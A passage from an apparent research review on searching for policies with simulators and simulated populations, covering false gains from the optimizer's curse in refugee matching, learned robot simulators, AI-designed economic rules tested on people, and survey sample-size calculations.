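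| Huang and colleagues | Bandit algorithm | Users on a trained Qwen2.5 3B | Proposer learns from simulator | Repeated trials with feedback | Exchanges between opposing sides, or less misinformation | User behavior compared with Twitter data |
| Barnett and colleagues | Genetic algorithm | o3-mini, which writes and rates the stories | One model writes and rates | Generations of about 100 to 200 combinations | Harm reduction, cost and public support | 109 people rated 18 stories |

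The checks in the last column cover only the simulator's starting point or its ordinary behavior, so none of them measures what happened to real people under a policy that the search chose.

None of the four studies varied lineage while keeping the rest of the system fixed. They show that people have built the kind of system this report describes and that searching for policies in it can raise a simulated score, but not how much of the increase real people would experience.

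### The case for simulated test beds

The researchers mostly present their systems as ways to test ideas, not as replacements for real decisions. *LLM Economist* describes language models as practical test beds for policies long before anyone adopts them. Huang and colleagues point out that platforms usually test new policies on real users and so discover any harm only after it has happened. Barnett and colleagues see their method as a cheap way to decide which policies deserve a randomized trial.

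In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a design study about emergency preparedness, policymakers complained that existing tools leave out the social meaning behind people's decisions. One called the result a "blank human" model. The study concludes that simulations with language models can be useful if they are designed to fit an institution's practices and constraints, but that their results are hard to validate and their usefulness varies between areas of policy.

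Emergency planning may be one of the better uses of simulated populations. If a simulated crowd gets stuck at an exit, planners can inspect the exit, and checking a false alarm takes little time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 evacuation plans is riskier, because the search favors plans whose problems don't show up in the simulation. The city could similarly use its simulated residents to find objections to a toll, instead of using their approval to choose one.

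*LLM Economist* acknowledges that skills never change in its simulation and that it draws traits such as age and occupation from separate statistics, so it only approximates how those traits combine in real people. A city that simulated its residents this way could easily get the number of low-income early-shift drivers wrong. Barnett and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and note that their public ratings came from online workers, not a representative sample of citizens. They oppose using simulated public opinion as a substitute for human data.

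They suggest a procedure in which experts first remove unworkable measures and the algorithm then searches for combinations that reduce harm. Experts then estimate the costs, and the public votes on the results. The vote would bring in real people's views after the search, but voters would still have to guess what each combination would do.

### Conditions for use in policy

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for letting simulations inform important decisions. They worry about misuse as well as error. For example, a model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services or make deportations more effective.

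The first precondition is not to treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results. Luo and colleagues want developers to check such simulations against what the communities report and to state which behavior the model can't capture. If that isn't possible, the simulation should not cover those groups, and their exclusion should be noted in the policy record. They also warn that once a simulated result enters the record, later modelers may use it to calibrate new simulations. If the city's next simulator were calibrated on the last one's approval figures, it would share errors with the last one even if a different company had built it.

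The second precondition is that the people being simulated take part. They should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behavior before anyone builds the model, and they should be able to contest its results. In the imaginary city, early-shift drivers could have pointed out that no buses run when they leave for work. Their knowledge would help catch errors that both models share because it doesn't come from either model.

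The third is accountability. Luo and colleagues want the record to name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. They argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. They also call on developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation and how people have used it.

These proposals would make shared errors easier to find, although an outside auditor's model could still make the same mistakes as the city's simulator. The reports would be more useful if they also included the number of policies compared in the search and the names of the models that proposed, scored and reviewed them.

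Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly. In a poll they cite, only 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively, and politicians who rely on a faulty simulation could lose support. Companies already sell simulated audiences, mainly for marketing and design, but many of these use proprietary models and offer little help checking results against human data.

None of the studies in this section reports a government or campaign that chose between options by simulated approval and then published the real outcome. Such cases may exist but remain private, since campaigns have little reason to reveal how they test their messages. A public record of even one case, with the forecast, the number of options compared and the later result, would directly measure how much the forecast overstated the result for a policy that people lived under.

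## Tests in which the right answer is known

A researcher who builds an artificial world can set how well each policy works in it, then check a search's results against those known values. Bastani and colleagues used this kind of test when they found false gains of around 60 percent in refugee matching. Their models are much simpler than language models, so we can see where the false gain comes from and why a second model can appear to confirm it.

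### A world in which no assignment helps

American resettlement agencies choose where many newly arrived refugees will live. In 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed predicting each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then having a program pick the assignment with the highest predicted employment. Using American and Swiss data, they predicted employment 40 to 75 percent above the actual rate. Ahani and colleagues reported gains of 20 to 40 percent for a similar American system in 2021. The predictive model serves as the simulator, and each candidate policy assigns every refugee to a location. The search is extremely strong because, without limits on capacity, there are 43¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to send 1,000 refugees to 43 locations.

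Bastani and colleagues made up refugees whose ages, education, countries of origin and other traits followed the proportions in the 2018 paper. They then set each refugee's chance of finding work by a rule:

chance of work = ½ · (refugee's factor) + ½ · (location's factor).

Under this rule, moving from one location to another changes every refugee's chance of finding a job by the same amount. Suppose two refugees have factors of 0.8 and 0.2, and two locations with one place each have factors of 0.6 and 0.4. Sending the first refugee to the first location and the second to the other gives them chances of 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping them gives chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The expected number of jobs is one in both cases. More generally, all assignments that fill every place give the same expected number of jobs.

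The researchers trained each type of model on 33,000 past cases with random placements and used it to assign 1,000 new refugees to the 43 locations. They repeated this for 250 groups of new refugees.

| Model | How it predicts | False gain according to the model that chose | According to models fitted to resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO regression | One equation, with a penalty that removes weak effects | Moderate | At least as large |
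| Honest random forests | An average of many decision trees for each location | Moderate | Mostly gone |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Many small trees for each location, each correcting the last | Very large | Smaller but still large |

The figure of around 60 percent comes from the boosted trees, the method used in the 2018 paper. If a third of refugees would find work anyway, the model would lead the agency to expect 53 percent to find work.

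The last column repeats a check that Ahani and colleagues had used. They drew many new training sets from the original one, with some cases repeated and others missing, and fitted a new model to each. All these models predicted similar gains for the chosen assignment, which the researchers took as a sign that the result was robust. In the artificial world, 250 resampled LASSO models also agreed on a gain, but it was false. Each had the same form as the model that chose the assignment and much of the same data, so it could share that model's errors, as a closely related simulator could.

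The forests did well in this check, but Bastani and colleagues warn against relying on them. In other versions of the simulation, resampled forests were far off in both directions, and LASSO and forests were sometimes more biased than boosted trees.

### A straight line through a peaked curve

Two models can make the same error even when they have no data in common. Bastani and colleagues show this with a single variable. In the imaginary city, it could be t, the share of toll revenue returned to residents as rebates. Suppose approval rises in a straight line from zero at t = 0 to a peak at t₀. It then falls in a straight line to zero at t = 1, because a city that returns all the revenue can't afford to run the charge.

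A developer has perfect records from cities that tried every share equally often, and fits a line through zero, so that predicted approval is βt. The best slope is the average of t times approval, divided by the average of t². The first average is (1 + t₀)/6 times the peak approval and the second is 1/3, so

β = peak approval · (1 + t₀)/2.

If true approval peaks at 60 percent when t is 0.9, the line's slope is 57. Because the line never turns down, the search selects t = 1, where the forecast is 57 percent approval but true approval is zero.

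| Share at which approval peaks | Typical error across all shares | Forecast for the chosen policy | True approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 points | 57.0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 3.5 points | 59.7% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 1.1 points | 60.0% | 0% |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. As the peak moves toward the end, the line fits almost everywhere and the typical error shrinks, but the overstatement grows slightly.

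Suppose a second developer also fits a line, using records from different cities. With enough data, the slope is again 57, so the second model makes the same forecast. The models share no training cases, but their errors are identical because both are straight lines, so r would be 1 in the two-model calculation. A model that could fit a curve would have predicted zero at t = 1, even if trained on the first developer's records. In this example, a second model is useful only if it is of a different kind.

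Real approval is unlikely to collapse so suddenly. Bastani and colleagues needed the sudden drop because their example has only one variable. With many traits and 43 locations, far more combinations are rare, and a simple model can be badly wrong about them without losing much overall accuracy.

### A flexible model with the same problem

Using a flexible model doesn't always solve the problem, because the penalty built into most such models, called *regularization*, can also create a shared error.

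Suppose an agency has sent nearly all refugees to location B and very few to location A. Let x measure a refugee's job prospects in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the true result differs from the average by 10x points at either location. The model has one coefficient for x and a second that applies only at B. The data from B show that the two must add up to 10, but the few refugees at A provide little evidence of how to divide that total. A common penalty adds up the squares of the coefficients. This penalty is 50 for coefficients of 5 and 5 but 100 for the correct 10 and 0, so it pushes the model toward 5 and 5.

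| Refugee's prospects | True result at either location | Predicted at B | Predicted at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| x = 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The model's predictions are right for B, where nearly everyone went. At A it predicts results too close to average, so A looks better for anyone with below-average prospects. If the agency sends those people to A, the model forecasts an average gain of 2.0 points over sending everyone to B, but the true gain is zero.

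A second sample would also contain few refugees at A, so a model fitted to it would divide the coefficient in nearly the same way and predict nearly the same gain. Bastani and colleagues prove that as samples grow and the share of refugees at A shrinks, the model's average error can fall to zero while the false gain remains. If the share at A stayed fixed, enough data would remove the problem.

### Why the usual checks pass

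Splitting the data removes only part of the error. The second model's error about policy p is b(p) + n(p), where b is the part that recurs in every sample and n is noise from this sample. If the first model chose the policy p\*, the noise n(p\*) averages zero, because the second sample had no influence on the choice. But b(p\*) remains, and the first model has the same b, so it tended to choose a policy for which b is high.

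Accuracy is an average over past cases, but a search can move people into combinations that were rare in the past. Calibration has the same weakness. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the cases to which it gives a 50 percent chance turn out well. Suppose a model gave 1,000 past placements a 50 percent chance of leading to work. The true chance was 51 percent for 950 of them and 31 percent for the other 50, which shared an unusual combination of refugee and location. The average is exactly 50 percent, so the model counts as calibrated. If the new plan consists mostly of the unusual combination, the agency will expect half of the refugees placed that way to find work, but only about 31 percent will.

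Researchers have widely relied on such checks. Bastani and colleagues searched a decade of articles in the journal *Management Science* and found 55 that reported improvements from policies learned from data. Of these, 53 estimated the improvement with a predictive model, and many gave no reason to trust the estimate. Others cited accuracy, random assignment in the past data, a flexible model or separate samples. The survey did not determine how many of the 53 reported gains were false.

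According to Bastani and colleagues, the danger is greatest with a medium amount of data. Models trained on very little data are visibly unreliable, so nobody trusts them, and when there is a great deal of data, researchers can check a policy without a model. Data on about 30,000 refugees is enough to train a convincing model but not enough to check a policy precisely without one.

### Counting the refugees who happened to match

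The check without a model is *inverse probability weighting*. It uses only those refugees whom the agency happened to send where the new plan would have sent them. Each counts in proportion to one over the probability of that placement. If the agency sent people to a small town 2 percent of the time, a matching refugee there stands for 50. The estimated employment rate is

Σ (Yᵢ / πᵢ) / Σ (1 / πᵢ),

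where both sums cover only the matching refugees, Yᵢ is 1 if refugee i found work and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of the placement.

The method needs no predictions, so it can't repeat a model's errors. However, it works only if each refugee had some chance of being sent to the location the plan assigns them, and if the agency's past choices didn't depend on something that affects employment but is missing from the records, such as an officer's impression of who was most determined.

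The method's estimates have high variance. If all 43 locations were equally likely, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have placements that match the new plan. With an employment rate of 34 percent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 24,000 refugees. In the artificial world, the method was right on average for every type of model, but individual estimates varied too much to be useful. An agency that had both a stable forecast of a large gain and a noisy estimate near zero might well believe the forecast.

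A compromise, *augmented* weighting, starts from the model's forecast and adds the model's weighted errors for the matching refugees. It removes the model's bias on average if the placement probabilities are right, and it varies less than simple weighting if the model is good. It uses real outcomes to adjust predictions, like the small human sample that corrects a large simulated one.

### What the real refugee data show

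Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to both refugee-matching teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026) by applying these methods to records from Global Refuge, one of the largest American resettlement agencies. They evaluated the original 2018 assignments and a new set for everyone the agency placed in 2016. They used Bayesian trees for the new set, which combine the data with a prior belief that most effects are modest.

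Some locations had received less than 1 percent of refugees, which makes the weights very large. In some tests, the researchers therefore pooled these locations into one and chose among them at random. The table gives estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The actual employment rate was about 34 percent in both sets.

| Assignments | Model's own forecast | Simple weighting | Augmented weighting |
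|---|---|---|---|
| Original, boosted trees | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Original, small locations pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| New, Bayesian trees | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| New, small locations pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |

The researchers also tried a version of augmented weighting with smaller variance, estimated the placement probabilities another way, and assigned refugees one by one as they arrived. All 30 resulting estimates were positive, ranging from 1.6 to 20.7 points, but six of the intervals extended below zero. The estimates come from the same refugees, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate studies.

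Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results. They suggest that regularization may have made their models' predictions too cautious. A model that identifies which refugees suit which locations but underestimates how much the match matters can find a good assignment and still predict too small a gain. Regularization can also create a difference where none exists, as it did in the artificial example with locations A and B, and which effect is larger depends on the data.

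The estimates show no sign that the forecasts were too high, but they can't rule it out. For the original assignments without pooling, the augmented estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 23, so the forecast of 13 could be about right, or well above or below the truth. Bastani and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't prove the real assignments ineffective. The remaining dispute is over whether to rely on a predictive model to evaluate a policy. They argue that nobody should, while the reply offers a case in which such forecasts seem to have held up, although it took real outcomes to find that out.

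*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) has since settled part of the question. For the trial, the Swiss migration authority randomly gave about 2,000 refugee cases either an optimized recommendation or one that imitated the usual procedure, and neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton, so the algorithm could not succeed just by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

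Over three years, refugees in the optimized group worked more of the time than those in the other group, who worked 22.3 percent of the time. The difference was 2.2 percentage points (confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), a gain of about 10 percent. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023 the gain was 3.9 points, or about 17 percent, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They found no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had made the labor market different from the one the model learned from.

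Matching can therefore raise employment, but the gain was much smaller than the 40 to 75 percent the 2018 models predicted. Overstatement explains at most part of the difference. The trial's model also had no data on education, work experience or language skills, strict quotas limited its choices, and the outcome was time in work over three years. Bansak and colleagues expect larger gains where the data are better and the rules looser, which is plausible but would need its own trial.

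### Robots that fell outside their simulator

In the refugee problem, a program searched a fixed set of predictions. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined control policies that learn by acting inside a simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from recent states and commands, and each policy is scored on how well it makes the simulated robot walk. Singh then tested the policies in a separate physics model that he had built by hand.

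He rebuilt a published simulator and trained three versions on recordings from the original release.

| Simulator used for training | Policy's score in that simulator | Episodes with a fall in the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| Published version | 2.07 | 10% |
| Rebuilt, first version | 5.13 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, second version | 3.95 | 100% |
| Rebuilt, third version | 3.79 | 100% |

The three policies with the highest scores fell in all 80 physics episodes, but in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside the rebuilt simulators. These simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training, but the recordings showed 200 seconds of flawless walking with no falls. Even when Singh gave the simulators the true events leading up to a fall, they predicted it in at most 12 percent of cases. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the original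 developers' policy does, which makes this an extremal failure in the sense of Goodhart's law.

Singh did not test a policy from one rebuilt simulator inside another, so it is unclear whether one simulator would have repeated the other's mistakes. Another version, trained on the same recordings but with five sets of predictions instead of one, did predict falls for a policy that fell in physics, so a gap in shared data does not always lead two models to make the same error.

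Better prediction did not reliably produce better policies. Singh made 18 copies of the published simulator and trained each a little further on data from his physics model. All 18 then predicted the physics model's behavior more accurately over one and eight time steps, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk properly, including the three copies with the smallest one-step error.

A better guide was to run the original developers' walking policy in each simulator and see whether it still walked. For a city, the equivalent would be to simulate New York's $9 toll and compare the result with what happened there. But Singh notes that the walking policy and the published simulator share an origin, so his test may partly measure how far each copy has moved from that origin. Similarly, a language model may reproduce New York's result because its training data included reports of it.

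The audit's evidence is narrow. One person carried it out, and it covered one robot and one gait, with no tests on a real robot. The published simulator's own policies were also unsteady, and in a later round the robot fell in 37 percent of episodes.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain why such failures are hard to avoid with ordinary training. Developers train a simulator to be accurate on average, but a policy can return again and again to the one situation where it is wrong. They propose training the simulator to minimize its largest error about any policy's value:

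minimize, over simulators, the maximum over policies of |true value − simulated value|.

One program searches for policies whose effects the simulator predicts poorly. Developers then collect real data about those policies and train the simulator on it. In experiments on simple control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. A city would still have to survey residents about a toll, but it could use the same idea to decide which versions to ask about.

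### From small models to language models

The 60 percent figure can't be used to estimate how much a language model would overstate approval of a toll. Language models are flexible enough to fit a peaked curve, and they learn from far more than 33,000 cases. Their training data also describes many policies that failed, whereas the data used to rebuild the robot simulators included no falls. Two companies' models have broadly similar designs, but none of these studies shows how much of their shared error comes from that similarity.

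The mechanism behind the false gains is more likely to carry over. The penalized regression had data on few refugees at location A, so it applied the pattern from B. The simulator in the invented toll example did the same with early-shift drivers. In both cases the model is accurate for the majority, but the search favors a policy whose apparent advantage comes from the model's predictions for the minority. A second model with the same gap in its data makes the same substitution, even if it was trained on different text.

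Inverse probability weighting only partly applies here, because no city has records of residents living under randomly chosen tolls. A city could instead show each survey respondent one randomly chosen version of the charge. If every resident would face the same version, the average answer is an unbiased estimate of current opinion about it, and the standard corrections for the optimizer's curse apply. The estimates would again be imprecise, since 8,000 respondents split among 160 versions leaves 50 answers per version and a standard error of about seven points. If the city tailors rebates to each resident's traits, it needs a model to predict how different residents would respond to different rebates, and Bastani and colleagues show that the standard corrections can then fail.

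A city could also borrow the idea of a world in which no policy helps by writing 160 leaflets about the same toll that differ only in paragraph order. Approval a year after the charge begins should hardly depend on that order, so any lead that persists over repeated simulations is false. If the adviser also prefers the leading leaflet without seeing the scores, it shares that error with the simulation. The city could vary search strength by searching 10, 40 or 160 leaflets, and separately vary lineage by trying advisers of different origins, all at little cost. The test would miss errors about prices and exemptions, including the one about early-shift drivers.

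## Trials with people of policies designed in simulation

In at least three projects, researchers have optimized a policy on simulated people and then tried it on real ones. The policies were rules for small online economies in which participants earned real money. The simulated people were neural networks that had learned to play one game, not language models. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field, which also includes auction design.

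### Taxes learned from simulated workers

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built an economy in which four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. A neural network controls each worker and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most money after tax for the least work. Another network, the planner, sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten tax periods, and the program returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The main score is equality times productivity.

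Because the workers and the planner learn at the same time, a tax that scores well at first may fail once the workers adapt. In a second paper called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) first train the workers under random taxes, so that the workers can respond to a wide range of rates before the planner starts optimizing. They also tested the method on a simple economy for which Saez's formula gives the best rates, and the planner found nearly the same rates.

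In the 2020 simulations, the planner's taxes scored 16 percent higher than Saez's. Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to play in groups of four. Participants played under no taxes, US federal rates, Saez's rates and the planner's rates, in random order. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their after-tax income and how much they had worked.

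The game for people was simpler than the simulation. It had no trading, because none of the trading screens the researchers tried was usable enough. Only building counted as work. The planner's tax rates also stayed fixed, whereas in the simulation they changed from one tax period to the next.

This last change matters most for comparing prediction with result, because the 16 percent gain appears to come from the changing rates, which nobody tried on people. The fixed rates were only competitive with Saez's, both in simulation and in 51 games with 58 human participants. In a second batch of 60 games, which measured welfare with more weight on poorer players, the planner's rates did significantly better than all three alternatives. The fixed rates therefore did at least as well with people as expected from the simulation, but we can't tell from the trial whether the 16 percent gain was overstated.

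Two choices by the researchers could have favored the planner. They dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, usually a sign of connection trouble or inactive players. If a tax discouraged people from working, this rule could also have removed that tax's worst games. They also picked the fixed rates from several candidates and mention that some planners' rates transferred less well. If they learned this from trials with people, the reported result is the best of the few they tried.

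People played quite differently from the simulated workers. They blocked each other's access to wood and stone, sometimes trapped one another in corners, and produced so much less that the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. The taxes still ranked in a similar order, as they would if the simulator's errors were about the same size under every tax.

### A rule that had to win votes

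*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the project closest to a search for approval. In each round of its game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule divides it among the players. One player always receives 10 coins a round, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is at most 10.

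The researchers wanted a rule that players would prefer to three familiar ones. The first pays everyone an equal share, and the second pays players in proportion to the coins they contribute. The third, which the researchers call liberal egalitarian, pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contribute. If one player gives both of her 2 coins and another gives 5 of his 10, the liberal egalitarian rule pays her twice as much as him.

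They trained virtual players to imitate more than 4,000 earlier participants. A virtual player predicts how many coins a person would contribute next, and votes between rules A and B according to

chance of voting for A = 1 / [1 + exp(−1.4 · (R_A − R_B))],

where R is the player's total payout under a rule, with each round's payout divided by the coins the player received that round. A player whose R is 0.5 higher under A votes for A 67 percent of the time. The researchers chose this formula because relative payout had been the best predictor of people's votes in pilot games.

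A planner network then learned to divide the fund to win votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which the virtual players had ranked as the strongest rival. Training took 10,000 steps with 2,048 simulated votes each, or about 20 million votes in total. The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins.

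In the main trial, 2,508 new participants played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues published the virtual players' votes in their preprint, so the predicted votes can be compared with the participants' votes. The predictions below weight each distribution of coins by the number of human votes.

| Rival rule | Predicted vote for planner's rule | Actual vote |
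|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| Proportional to contribution | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 51.5% | 53.8% |

The planner's rule won every contest by more than predicted, and the predicted order of the rivals was correct. The optimizer's curse would lead one to expect smaller margins than predicted after such a long search. (The paper's text gives 54.5 percent for the last contest, but the vote counts in its table work out to 53.8 percent.)

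One reason may be that the voting formula left out something people liked about the planner's rule. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues found that payouts and contributions did not fully explain people's votes for that rule over the second and third rivals. They found no such unexplained support when the rival was equal shares. The size of the predicted lead also depended partly on the researchers' choice of 1.4 in the formula, because a smaller number would have moved every predicted vote closer to 50 percent. They report that changing this number over a wide range hardly changed the rule the planner learned.

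The totals also hide a large error. Here are the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, broken down by how many coins the three other players received.

| Coins for the other three players | Predicted vote for planner's rule | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The virtual players predicted that the planner's rule would win narrowly at every level of inequality. Real players strongly preferred it where coins were equal but rejected it where coins were most unequal, and there the prediction was almost eight points too high. When the researchers pooled the most unequal groups with the next most unequal ones, they found no reliable preference for either rule.

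### What happened when the simulator was worse

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical planner on simulated players that had learned to maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. These "rational" players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two simulators differed only in how players contributed.

When players received unequal numbers of coins, the second planner learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. Real players with 10 coins soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of 736 new participants, 57 percent preferred the rule from the planner trained on imitations of people. When all players received the same number of coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

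This experiment is unusual because it kept the planner's design and the amount of training fixed, changed the simulator, and let real people vote on the results. It shows that a simulator's errors can lose a policy votes. It doesn't show how an adviser's prior assumptions about people would have affected the results, because neither planner had any before training.

The planner also did better than human designers. The researchers trained 61 former players to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but about 63 percent of the votes went to the planner's rule. The designers had practiced on only three full games. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues warn that a system built to win votes could favor a majority at a minority's expense, and they do not want AI to make policy without human decisions.

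### Sharing a common pool

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to maximize players' earnings instead of their votes. Each round, a planner divides a pool of up to 200 units among four players. The players keep some of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40 percent. If everyone returns 1/1.4, or about 71 percent, a full pool stays full. Anyone who returns less earns more in that round, but if too many do so, the pool runs out and never recovers.

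The researchers again trained virtual players on human games and the planner on virtual players. They tested four rules on 160 groups of new participants, who played for 40 rounds. The planner's rule produced about 150 percent more earnings than the best of the three simpler rules, a proportional rule that paid players in proportion to what they had returned. Under the planner's rule, 65 percent of games lasted to the end with at least one active player, and in 55 percent of those all four players were still active. No game under the proportional rule ended with all four players active. The planner had learned to pay nothing to players who returned nothing, usually for one to five rounds, and then to make them a generous offer.

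Plots of predicted and actual outcomes overlapped closely for all four rules. In simulations with the virtual players, games that were allowed to continue lasted 271 rounds on average under the planner's rule, compared with 105 under the proportional rule. The trial stopped at 40 rounds, so it couldn't test those predictions.

Because the planner's rule was hard to explain, the researchers designed a simple one with similar behavior. If R is the size of the pool, player i receives

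w · R/4 + (1 − w) · R · (player i's share of the last round's returns), where w = (R/200)^k.

They tried 101 values of k on the virtual players and kept the best, which was about 22. Under this rule, everyone receives the same amount when the pool is full. When the pool falls to 180, only 10 percent of the money is divided equally, and at 100 almost none is. In simulation, the rule did about as well as the planner, although the virtual players were built without data from people playing under it. With new participants, both rules beat the proportional one, and earnings under the two did not differ significantly.

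In their preprint, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues then retrained the virtual players on all the data collected so far, including games under the two successful rules, and used these players to train a new planner. In a trial with 80 groups per rule, the new planner produced higher earnings than the simple rule but also more inequality. Participants clearly preferred the simple rule, calling it fairer and easier to understand. However, they had received a full explanation of how the simple rule worked, while they were told only that the planner aimed to help everyone earn as much as possible. This difference may account for some of their preference.

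In the last trial, groups played three games in a row. Earnings under the new planner rose from the first game to the third, while those under the proportional rule fell, so a rule's effects can change as people get used to it.

### Why the rules worked on people

One explanation for the policies' success with people is that the simulators had learned from people playing the same game. The experiment with "rational" players is the best evidence for this. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues' simulated workers had never learned from people, and the fixed tax rates designed with them still did well. But the simulation had predicted only a small advantage for those rates, so there was little to lose in the trial with people.

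Repeated data collection probably helped too. The virtual voters were trained partly on games played under earlier versions of the planner's rule, and the simulated common-pool players were trained on 234 games played under a prototype of the planner. The search therefore ended near rules that people had already played under, unlike a search that arrives at a $90 toll. It is less clear how much the final retraining added. Players earned significantly more under the new planner than under the simple rule, which had not been true of the old planner, but the second trial had twice as many groups per rule and so could detect a smaller difference.

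Some of the policies had few adjustable parts. The simple pool rule has one, and the tax schedule has one rate per bracket. But simplicity can't have been essential, because the common-pool planner, a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, also transferred to people. The games may also have protected against errors because every rule could only divide money that existed, and players experienced the result before they voted or earned their bonus, so no rule could win on the promise of a rebate that never came.

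The planners also shared no lineage with the simulated people. They started with random settings, so they brought no mistaken beliefs with them. But everything they learned about people came from the simulation, as with the bandit algorithm on the simulated social network, so they could not have provided an independent check on it. *LLM Economist*, by contrast, used one language model as both planner and workers, but did not test its taxes on people. The trials with people therefore don't show whether shared lineage would have made the results worse.

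A city can't test pilot versions of a toll on thousands of residents, who don't form separate groups of four anyway. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) addresses part of this problem by examining whether a planner can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only with their neighbors and some have many more neighbors than others.

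### Winners chosen by language models

Language models can easily simulate responses to almost any message or policy, but trials that test the winner of a large simulated search on people are harder to find. El and Zou ran a similar trial, in which sales pitches did about as well with real customers as with simulated ones, but it compared two versions of one model rather than the best of many messages with a random selection.

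Other researchers run matching experiments on people and simulated people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), both rank the same four chatbots. GPT-4o plays each participant, based on that person's demographics and description of their values. In one condition it ranks the chatbots after reading the real participant's conversations, and in the other it holds its own conversations first. If its rankings failed to match the participant's only in the second condition, the fault would lie in how the simulated person talks rather than in how it judges. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) has GPT-4o and people edit summaries for particular audiences and compares algorithms that learn from their edits. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) checks simulated effects of interventions against published human data. This saves the cost of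 a new trial but can only cover interventions that someone has already tried.

To learn whether winners are especially overrated, a city could simulate 160 versions of its charge and survey people about the top ten and ten random ones. It should expect the winners to lose more points from the ordinary optimizer's curse alone. Under the earlier assumptions, a version loses half of its lead over the average version, which is about 7.5 points for a winner 15 points ahead and two for a version four points ahead. If the winners lost a larger *fraction* of their lead than the random versions did, that would suggest the search had found rare flaws or heavy-tailed errors.

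The common-pool trial comes closest to such a comparison. It tested one rule found by search and three that were not, and the researchers found no larger gap between prediction and result for the searched rule than for the others. This is weak evidence because the trial tested only four rules, and it concerns a simulator built from human play.

### How many people a final check needs

Suppose the search leaves two finalists, and the simulator puts one ahead by five points. The city wants to know whether that lead is real. It shows each version to a separate random sample of n residents, and true approval is 55 percent for one version and 50 percent for the other. The difference between the two survey results has a standard error of

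√[(0.55 · 0.45 + 0.50 · 0.50) / n] = √(0.4975 / n).

By the usual standard, the city will call the lead real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true lead has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.80 in total. Five points must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

n = 2.80² · 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The city needs about 1,560 people per version, or 3,120 altogether. With half as many, it would miss a real five-point lead almost half the time.

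Asking everyone about both versions requires fewer participants. If 15 percent of residents approve only of the first version and 10 percent only of the second, about 780 people are enough, because those who approve of both or neither no longer add noise to the comparison. But people may judge a $9 toll more favorably after reading about a $15 one.

The city would need to survey more people if residents discussed the toll in groups first. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues adjusted their statistics because players who had shared a game tended to vote alike. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2 between answers within a group, the city would need 1 + 3 · 0.2 = 1.6 times as many people, or about 2,500 per version.

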